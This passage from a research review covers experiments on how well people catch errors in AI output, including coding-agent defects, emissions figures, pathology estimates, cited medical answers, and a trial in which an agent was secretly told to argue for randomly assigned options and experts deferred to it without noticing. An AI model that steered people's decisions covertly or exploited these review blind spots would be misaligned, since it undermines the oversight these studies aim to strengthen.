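| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled each other out. But a company that already has Sonnet's answers needs people mainly for the items in the last column. With Sonnet's help, opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7%, so even an ideal chooser would have scored only about 72%.

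The list of possible answers rarely helped raters notice Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the chatbot replies. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, since both tasks have only two possible answers.

In one conversation, an assistant gave a user health statistics that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three raters who worked without help called the reply deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the reply was truthful. Two of the three raters who saw the list of possible readings agreed with Sonnet, although the list also included the opposite reading.

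Gemini's method was supposed to leave the hard parts to people, but on the cultural knowledge questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show what effect the help had. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. On the robot tasks, 11 people worked without help and 43 worked with Gemini's questions. The grades in the table are also based on answers that Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own, which were not always the answers raters saw. On some factual questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people.

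Even so, with both kinds of help, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the items the AI got wrong. Explanations had the same two-sided effect in the randomised experiment on beer reviews and law school questions, so the help probably caused some of the fall.

### Why routing rules gained almost nothing

An organisation could have people answer without help, then use a *routing rule* to choose between their answer and the AI's for each item. Shi and colleagues tested such rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. For each combination, they picked the rule that did best on the test items, which makes the rules look better than they are. Even so, these rules averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the people alone or the AI alone.

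A rule helps only if it can identify cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right, and confidence is a poor guide to these. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the three human raters, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the AI's errors were also completely consistent. On unsafe robot tasks, one rule compared how often Sonnet repeated its answer with how well the human raters agreed, and kept Sonnet's answer in a tie. The rule discarded 39 correct human answers because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer every time.

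An AI's uncertainty does not mean that people know better. When Sonnet's answers to a question varied, people were right in 33 disagreements on cultural questions and Sonnet in 17, but on reasoning puzzles Sonnet was right in 17 and people in 11. Sending every uncertain case to a person would therefore improve accuracy on the cultural questions but reduce it on the puzzles.

### Where checks on a coding agent's work fail

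In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what 36 people with at least basic Python knowledge did while checking the work of a coding agent, software that writes and changes programs by itself. Each participant completed two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a *silent defect* that the automatic checks missed, and one with a *visible defect* that failed the checks and came with a comment pointing to the problem. Participants could submit a program only after it passed the checks, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

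In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects. One participant had no usable result for one silent defect, which leaves 71 attempts.

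| Step | Both rounds (71) | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the automatic one | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it, including two fixes by other routes | 28 | 10 | 18 |

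Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In six of the 43 failures, they relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23, they ran only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five more, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In these 34 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have shown them the problem. In five others, they produced such evidence but misread it, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

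These results show that an activity log may reveal little about validation quality. A manager who counted only whether people did any extra check would have found that they did so 92% of the time.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they did not. Only one of 12 people fixed a defect that merged back-to-back gym classes into one, yet average confidence on that task was 4.08.

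People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make people feel they were thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes), but the longer time includes repairing the program.

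The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. They checked about as often, but more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. Between the rounds, participants saw which of their first three programs were correct. This feedback may have taught them to check better, but by the second round they also had more practice and reason to expect further defects. One participant suspected "a trap in the questions" after failing a task. Every participant received the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

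**Silent and visible errors.** The visible defects hardly tested people's ability to detect errors, because a comment described the problem and participants could not continue until the program passed. Participants' behavior afterwards is more informative. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only one of 11 when one correct program came in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success may undo the effect. But the second group contained only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

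### Does having to correct errors weaken checking?

A reviewer who rejects an AI's answer often has to supply a better one, while accepting it takes one click. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this extra work changes how people review. They showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, which participants marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled the errors.

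Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The researchers also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a 75p bonus. They scored participants only on the last seven figures, four of which were incorrect.

People who had to supply corrections rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. The abstract presents the missed errors as the main result, but this group's overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy did not differ measurably in a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics.

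The requirement therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures, but not much better or worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, it mainly raised the criterion for rejecting a figure, which can help or harm depending on how common and how serious errors are. If the supplier analyst had to write a memo for every label she rejected, she would probably let more of the risky suppliers through and also arrange fewer unnecessary second sources.

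Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct those the first group rejects. Another option is to require effort whether the reviewer accepts or rejects an answer. In the randomised experiment in *Think Before You Accept*, students had to justify in writing their decisions to adopt or reject AI suggestions about their essays, so accepting everything no longer saved them work. This made them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the two results are consistent. Reviewers are discouraged from rejecting answers when only rejection requires extra work, but requiring work for either choice can improve their decisions.

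The bonus had no measurable effect, unlike the payments for each right answer in the film experiments. It may have been a weak incentive because it was small and only one in ten people would win it. Participants may also have been trying hard already, in which case money could not make up for their lack of knowledge about emissions accounting. The first three figures made no measurable difference either.

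Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Rejecting more figures raised their accuracy because most of the scored figures were wrong. With an AI that errs 2% of the time, the same habit would probably lower accuracy. An organisation that chose sceptics as reviewers because of this result might therefore not benefit unless missed errors harm it much more than needless rejections do.

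### What predicted a catch

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about how a program should behave. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

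The table compares catch rates from the four studies. For the coding agent, it counts only defects that participants also fixed.

| Study | Error in the AI's output | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Unsafe plan for a household robot, judged without AI help | 90% |
| Beck and colleagues | Misspelled or invented figure | 82% |
| Beck and colleagues | Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | 77% |
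| Dissanayake and colleagues | Program ignores refunds | 75% |
| Kaufman and Murali | Incorrect assertion about a program | 49% |
| Beck and colleagues | Figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Program merges back-to-back classes | 8% |

Whether people caught an error depended more on its type than on anything the researchers varied. People easily caught a wrong figure when they only had to compare it with a table on the same screen. They did much worse when they had to apply a definition or think of a case that the supplied example did not cover. The exact rates are uncertain because some come from a single program or a few tables, but an organisation's overall catch rate still depends mostly on which errors were in its sample.

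Difficult cases also lead people to reject correct output. In the emissions experiment, 79% of participants rejected a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

Knowledge of the subject helped in the coding experiment. Participants who called themselves beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is plausible because people have to know what could go wrong before they can test for it.

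Time spent predicted success less consistently. It was strongly related to success in the coding experiment, partly because repairs take time. In the emissions experiment, it was uncorrelated with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better after controlling for their other characteristics. They also rejected more correct figures. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in time did not consistently come with higher accuracy.

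### Short sessions with many errors

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in a good tool's output. The coding agent's program was defective in four of six tasks, and four of the seven scored emissions figures were wrong. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which an AI model scored below 70% so that people would have enough to correct.

People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so catch rates in everyday work may be lower than these. Adding reviewers may not solve this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of rare cases can develop the same bias, so combining their answers does not cancel out their mistakes.

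Low stakes, however, may lead participants to check less than they would in practice. One participant in the coding experiment said they would have checked more for a serious task. Most of the reviewers also had no professional responsibility for what they approved, and Beck and colleagues doubt that results from crowd workers apply to experts.

The experiments were also short. Reviewers took about nine minutes on average to check ten emissions tables, which is hardly enough time to get tired or bored. None of the studies followed reviewers through months of work with one tool. An analyst who has used the same software for two years may have learned that it mislabels renamed firms and catch errors that a newcomer would miss, but she may also have stopped checking.

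Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, and some described the second outcome. One had checked the AI's work at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

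## Experiments with professionals

Professionals might do better than crowd workers because they can recognize wrong answers, or worse because they are busy and used to relying on their tools. In several recent experiments, doctors, data analysts and technology staff received AI help with tasks close to their own work.

### Pathologists who judged the same images twice

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the tissue are tumour cells, because the test may miss a mutation if there are too few. Pathologists usually estimate this by eye and often disagree. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage in 20 images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's prediction on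 the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

The average error of the estimates fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

To count harmful advice, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert moved from the right side to the wrong side, where the AI's prediction also lay. They call this an automation bias rate of 7%, but the 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Among cases where only the expert was right at first, the share of judgements overturned must be higher.

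Correct advice moved an expert to the right side in another 29 cases. Advice that changed the verdict therefore did slightly more harm than good, although advice made the estimates more accurate on average. Moving an estimate from 60% to 50% when the true figure is 45% removes most of the error but doesn't affect whether the laboratory can run the test, while a smaller move from 27% to 23% does.

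The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. An expert who said 27% in the first round and 23% in the second would count as biased whenever the AI's figure was also wrongly below 25%, even if she had ignored it. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI, so it could not measure how often such reversals happen without it. The round with the AI always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

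Time pressure did not make these reversals more common (19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it). The final estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), so Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the bias became more severe. This evidence is weak because each average covers only 19 widely varying estimates, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

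There is better evidence that time pressure made experts rely on the AI more. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it, they averaged 0.48 without the ten-second countdown and 0.54 with it. Some of the extra reliance may have been sensible, because their unaided estimates were worse under time pressure. In a real laboratory, the pressure comes from a long queue of samples, which may affect people differently from a countdown.

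### Doctors who could read the sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an AI that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers a question, and cites its sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer.

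Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved and one got worse. The table shows how they handled disagreements with CORA, depending on whether they thought at least one citation supported its answer.

| | Only CORA was right: doctor switched (RAIR) | Only the doctor was right: doctor kept the answer (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| A citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
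| No citation seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The doctors' RAIR and RSR add up to 129%, whereas random switching would give about 100%, so the doctors could tell good advice from bad. The crowd workers who planned meals for people with diabetes could not, as their total was about 95%. The two results are only roughly comparable because the crowd workers had a different task and no sources to read.

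Chanda and colleagues stress that RSR fell from 92% to 35%. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most doctors gave up a correct one. But the citations were also useful evidence. When a citation seemed to support CORA and either CORA or the doctor was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases, so following it was reasonable even though it sometimes led to a wrong answer. When no citation seemed to support it, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 cases, and doctors lost more correct answers than they kept by being reluctant to follow it.

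Based on the published counts, CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, five percentage points more often than the doctors who used it. Its advantage might be smaller with real patients, because their problems do not come with a list of possible answers.

The experiment also can't show that the citations caused the doctors' choices. Nobody randomly assigned supportive citations, and the doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously.

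Randomised trials also raise doubts about whether doctors add to what an AI can do alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises several. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the same group's later trial on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that doctors diagnosed better with AI help, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone.

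Those results combine the effects of good and bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues separated them by giving clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's predictions did not remove the effect. An older meta-analysis cited by Rosbach and colleagues similarly found that faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

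### What agreement hides

High agreement between doctors and an AI can mean either that the AI changes their minds or that they would have given the same answers anyway. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring *influence*, defined as an AI's capacity to change a person's decision or opinion, including their confidence in it. The paper applies influence metrics to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions.

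The supplier analyst's agreement with the software is 90%. Her change rate is 20%, meaning that she changed 20% of all her answers after a recommendation. Campagner and colleagues also divide a person's odds of being right with the AI by their odds of being right alone. The analyst was right 83% of the time with the software and 75% of the time alone.

Improvement ratio = (83/17) / (75/25) = 1.63

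An analyst who started with the same first answers and ignored every label would still agree with the software on 700 suppliers, or 70%. Her change rate would be zero and her improvement ratio would be 1, because the software would not have affected her decisions.

The change rate does not separate good changes from bad ones, so it needs to be used with a measure of accuracy. Another formula from Campagner and colleagues, used to compare groups of users, divides the average fall in a group's error rate by the spread of its members' error rates without AI. For example, if analysts' unaided error rates typically differ from the average by eight percentage points, a fall in the average from 25% to 17% gives a score of 1.

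In the four medical studies, clinicians and AI agreed on up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's influence varied considerably. It was highest for X-rays, with an index of 0.27. Clinicians reading MRI scans showed strong "self-anchoring", scoring 6.94. This appears to be the odds ratio of refused to accepted corrections, on which the supplier analyst scored 0.39. If so, the MRI readers accepted only about one correction in seven or eight. A hospital that measured only agreement could easily miss this under-reliance.

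Clinicians resisted advice on MRI scans more than on X-rays, but the reason is unclear from these comparisons because the studies differed in their cases and participants as well as in the type of image. A clinician may also change an answer because of a second look, which they might have taken without any advice.

### Setting the agent's preference by coin flip

Measures of good and bad changes need a correct answer, but many professional judgements have none. For example, an analyst may have to choose between two sound statistical methods that give different results. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that, in such work, the AI agent writes the code and runs the calculations while the expert makes the important decisions. Anthropic tested this assumption in a randomised trial, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren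 and Tamkin, reports the trial in full.

In one trial, fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of estimating what effect something had, evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the trial, lists the five decisions each specialist had to make.

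| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
| What to recommend | Expand the programme | End it |

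For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

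The coin flip lets researchers measure *deference*, or how far people let the agent settle a choice, without knowing which option is better. Suppose that all analysts ignore the agent and 80% of them prefer yield per hectare. Then 80% will choose it whether the agent argues for it or against it, so the difference between the two groups is zero and the agent had no effect. These analysts match the agent 80% of the time in one group and 20% in the other, which averages 50% if the groups are the same size. With equal groups, the share of choices that match the agent is always 50% plus half the difference in how often the two groups choose yield per hectare.

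On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, a difference of 72 percentage points. The table shows the four preregistered effects.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | < 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Making a recommendation that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
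| Switching after having taken a side on an analytical decision | 53 points | < 0.001 |

In the last row, participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to abandon it if the agent recommended the other option than if it agreed with them. The researchers' suggested remedy, asking analysts for their view before the agent gives its own, may therefore help less than hoped.

The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. A p-value of 0.069 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 35 points, so the agent's direct push may have had no effect or a large one. By then, the recommendation also had less room to vary, because the analysts already had an estimate and the cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3–4%.

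The agent could still affect the recommendation through the earlier analytical decisions that produced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This result needs replication because a prediction rule based on only fifty people can look more accurate than it is. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which gives slightly less protection against choosing analyses to fit the results.

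Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Their explanations therefore did not reliably show where their choices had come from.

These results do not show that the participants made mistakes, since both options were defensible and the agent gave honest reasons for the one it favoured. An analyst with no strong preference loses nothing by following a reasonable argument, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. But if an agent favours the same option for everyone, ten analysts who use it may reach the same conclusion and appear to confirm one another, even though the agent's preference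 settled all ten analyses.

The agent in the trial had instructions to favor one option, so an agent that presents both options evenly would probably have less effect. The participants also had little reason to resist the agent, because they knew nothing about the fictional cooperative beyond the material they were given. An analyst who had worked for a real cooperative might know why its members care more about costs than yields.

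The trial also does not show that the analysts would have done better without the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares them with analysts who worked without AI. It reports serious flaws in the method or code in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, with median times of 90 and 65 minutes respectively. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the coin flips determined only what the agent argued for, and all fifty participants had one. The report does not say who worked without AI or why, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

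### Finishing the work and understanding it

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company, who thought aloud while working with a coding agent. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task taken from a real hiring assessment that gave applicants several days. The agent's usual solution to this task was wrong, whereas either option in the farming trial was acceptable.

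The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute, such as a sharp drop in someone's activity. Without guidance, the agent tended to "predict" this substitute from the same variables it had used to construct it. This error, called *label leakage*, produces accuracy of 90% or more but gives no information about who will leave.

Fifteen participants trained a model. Eleven of the models had label leakage, and none of the participants who trained them noticed it. The table compares participants with more and less data-science expertise, based on their self-rated experience and skills.

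| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for valid methods | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own analysis | 51% | 22% |
| Missed label leakage in their model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Participants who left more of the work to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of it. One designer sent only two prompts. He gave the agent the whole task in the first and asked in the second whether its work met the requirements. He submitted a complete analysis but could answer none of the questions about how it worked. One data scientist could answer all of the questions but completed only an eighth of the task.

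The abstract also states that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence for this is weaker, since people who understood their analysis well averaged 62% for validity, compared with 51% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The scoring also favoured people who finished less, because it left out errors they had no chance to make. For example, someone who never trained a model could not lose points for label leakage.

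Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were much more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was not measurably more complete or valid. Novices rated their usual involvement about one point higher than the researchers rated their behaviour, on a five-point scale from leaving everything to the agent to doing everything oneself. Experts' ratings were close to the researchers' on average. Some of the novices' gap may reflect the unfamiliar task, since participants had described how they normally work.

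Afterwards, participants reviewed a flawed analysis without using AI. Seventy percent noticed that it wrongly left out employees who had not adopted the tool under study. Nobody noticed that the text discussed the meaning of a negative correlation that was practically zero (−0.005). Finding that error required comparing the text with the output it described, which even the data scientists did not do.

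### Does expertise protect?

Some of these results suggest that expertise reduces over-reliance on AI. In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants moved less towards the AI's prediction. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with over 15 years of experience moved about 0.18 less than those with under five. In the employee experiment, the only two people who noticed or deliberately avoided label leakage were data scientists. In the coding experiment described in the previous section, advanced programmers also fixed more hidden defects than beginners did.

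The pathology result is weaker support than it looks because only two participants had under five years of experience and the scale measures movement towards good and bad advice alike. An expert who ignores all the AI's advice would score zero, the same as one who receives only bad advice and rejects all of it. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced pathologists may underuse accurate predictions. The MRI readers' apparent reluctance to accept corrections suggests that this is a real risk.

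Evidence also suggests that expertise gives little protection. Four of the six experts who built an employee model missed the leakage, and three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. According to 凤凰网, neither research experience nor education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in Anthropic's trial.

That last finding provides little evidence about whether experts catch bad advice, mainly because the agent's advice contained no errors. Expertise helps people recognise a wrong answer, but it gives them less reason to resist a sound argument for one of two acceptable options. In addition, all fifty participants were specialists, so the trial compared experts only with other experts, and a sample of that size could miss a moderate difference.

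Expertise seems to make people better at checking AI output without ensuring that they do so. One of the experts who scored zero for understanding handed the whole employee task to several agents and ran out of time before he could review the result. He said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

None of these experiments tested lawyers, auditors or security analysts, whose work may offer more or fewer ways to check a suggestion. The participants also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. One data scientist who closely steered the agent in the employee experiment said that on ordinary days he and his colleagues "just look at the summaries and markdowns".

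## Design guidelines and their tests in enterprise tools

Several organisations publish advice on what an AI tool should show on screen, how users should be able to check its suggestions and what should happen when they reject one. The advice is mostly sensible, but there is more evidence that designers agree with it than that it helps people catch mistakes.

### What the guidelines recommend

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) consists of 18 cards, each with one guideline and an example from a Microsoft product. The guidelines cover four stages: when people start using a system, while they use it, when it is wrong, and over time. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library*, an online collection of design patterns, still uses the same 18 guidelines.

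Microsoft researchers collected more than 150 possible guidelines from research papers, internal documents and public articles. They applied a shorter list to popular products, had 49 designers and researchers do the same, and asked 11 experts to review the revised wording. This process can show that the guidelines make sense to designers and apply to real products, but not that people rely more appropriately on a product that follows them.

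None of the 18 guidelines is about helping users check an output. The closest is to make clear why the system did what it did, but an explanation can persuade people without making the answer easier to check. Microsoft's later work fills this gap. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) reviews about 60 papers on how over-reliance happens and how to measure and reduce it. Vorvoreanu (2024) said in a talk that a team from across the company was studying reliance on generative AI, particularly Microsoft's Copilot assistant. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) turns this research into a procedure for product teams. Microsoft's online guide, also called *Overreliance on AI*, gives the details.

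Teams first assess the risk by asking what mistakes the AI makes, how easily users can spot them, how much harm follows if users accept them, and which users are most likely to accept them. They also imagine a news headline about a failure, such as a company losing millions because it relied on faulty AI data. They then design for three goals: giving users a realistic idea of the system, signalling when to check its output, and making checking easier. The guide covers only tools whose output draws on a reliable source, such as a company database.

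Google's People + AI Guidebook gives similar advice. *39 Principles for Designing Human–AI Interaction*, by syntaxstream, summarises the guidebook together with IBM's principles for generative AI. According to this summary, designers should start from users' needs and a definition of success, set expectations, show where outputs come from and design for imperfection.

ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design, covers interactive systems in general and describes a design process rather than specific features. In their master's thesis, *Enhancing the User Experience for AI-driven Complex Knowledge Systems*, Claesson and Friberg (2025) quote the standards body's definition of usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals with "effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction". For the supplier analyst, effectiveness would mean correct final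 decisions, and efficiency would mean reaching them quickly. A survey that covers only whether analysts like the software does not measure effectiveness or efficiency.

The table groups the advice in Microsoft's two guides by purpose.

| Purpose | Advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the system can do | Describe its abilities and typical mistakes | A short introduction at first use |
| Show how sure it is | Say how often it errs and mark doubtful output | Highlighting words to which the model gave a low probability |
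| Make checking cheap | Reduce the effort of verification | Sources next to the answer |
| Make correction easy | Let users edit or dismiss output quickly | A button for editing an AI-written image description |
| Slow people down where mistakes are costly | Add time or a question before acceptance | A confirmation dialogue |

Some of this advice is hard to follow. Under the 2019 guidelines, designers should help users understand how often the system may make mistakes. The example is an Office feature named "Ideas" and labeled "Preview". Users can infer from these words that the output may be imperfect, but not whether one suggestion in five is wrong or one in 500. The manufacturer could be more specific by telling its analyst that the software is correct for about 85% of all suppliers, and for about two thirds of those where her own first answer differs from the software's label.

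*Reframing UX Research for GenAI* (UXmatters, 2024) points out that slowing people down conflicts with a traditional rule of interface design, "don't make me think". Since cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance in experiments but barely improved overall accuracy, designers who add it to every decision may annoy users for little benefit. Making corrections easy may matter more than it seems, because reviewers of emissions tables were more reluctant to reject figures when they had to type in corrections.

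Two of the 2019 guidelines are that designers should update the system cautiously and tell users what is new. An update can make a user's experience with the old version misleading. Suppose the analyst has learned that the software mislabels renamed firms, and a new version fixes the problem. Unless someone tells her, she will go on rejecting labels that are now correct.

Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that teams therefore need to test them with users. For example, according to Microsoft's online guide, people may trust an answer more just because it comes with sources.

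### From "make outputs verifiable" to a test

Evaluators can test the principle "make outputs verifiable" only after specifying what it requires of a particular tool. For the supplier software, it might require that an analyst can find the evidence behind any "risky" label and judge within a minute whether that evidence supports the label.

A link to the exact line in the source could meet this requirement. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (Yun, Feng et al., 2025) recommends search that identifies the document, line and timestamp behind a statement. A link to an 80-page annual report would also count as showing a source, but the analyst would still have to do most of the searching.

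"Safe" labels need a different feature because they mostly mean that the software found nothing worrying, which no single line of text can prove. The tool could list the documents it searched, with their dates, so that the analyst notices if the latest accounts are missing.

The manufacturer then needs a falsifiable prediction, such as that the links will raise the analysts' catch rate from 27% to 40% while the false rejection rate stays at 7% and the average review at six minutes. All three figures are necessary. At a 40% catch rate, d′ would rise from 0.85 to 1.22 if the false rejection rate stayed at 7%. If that rate rose to 13%, d′ would be only 0.87, so the analysts would only have become more suspicious. And if reviews took twice as long, the extra time might explain the extra catches.

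To test the claim, the manufacturer could show links for a random half of the labels or to a random half of the analysts. Randomising labels requires fewer analysts, but they may learn from the links what good evidence looks like and then check the labels without links better too, which would hide part of the effect. Randomising analysts avoids most of this problem but requires more of them, because their skills differ.

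The test would need roughly 200 wrong labels with links and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 40%, and more if some analysts are much better than others. If the software errs 15% of the time, analysts would have to review about 2,700 labels, which would take about 270 hours. If it errs 2% of the time, they would have to review about 20,000, so the manufacturer would probably have to use seeded errors.

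Microsoft's guide suggests usability tests that record accuracy, time and satisfaction. Teams should calculate accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs, because overall accuracy obscures most of the effect. If the links worked exactly as predicted, the analyst's overall accuracy would rise only from 83% to 85%, which is the software's accuracy without any review. The links could therefore pass their test without making label review worthwhile, unless missing a risky supplier does more harm than arranging an unnecessary second source.

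Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, tested a simpler feature in a controlled experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. This is good evidence that sources can help, but sources can also mislead. In the experiment with dermatologists, most doctors gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. A link to an exact line would probably help most where the analyst can easily tell whether the line supports the label, as with an insolvency notice.

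### Validating the tool before release

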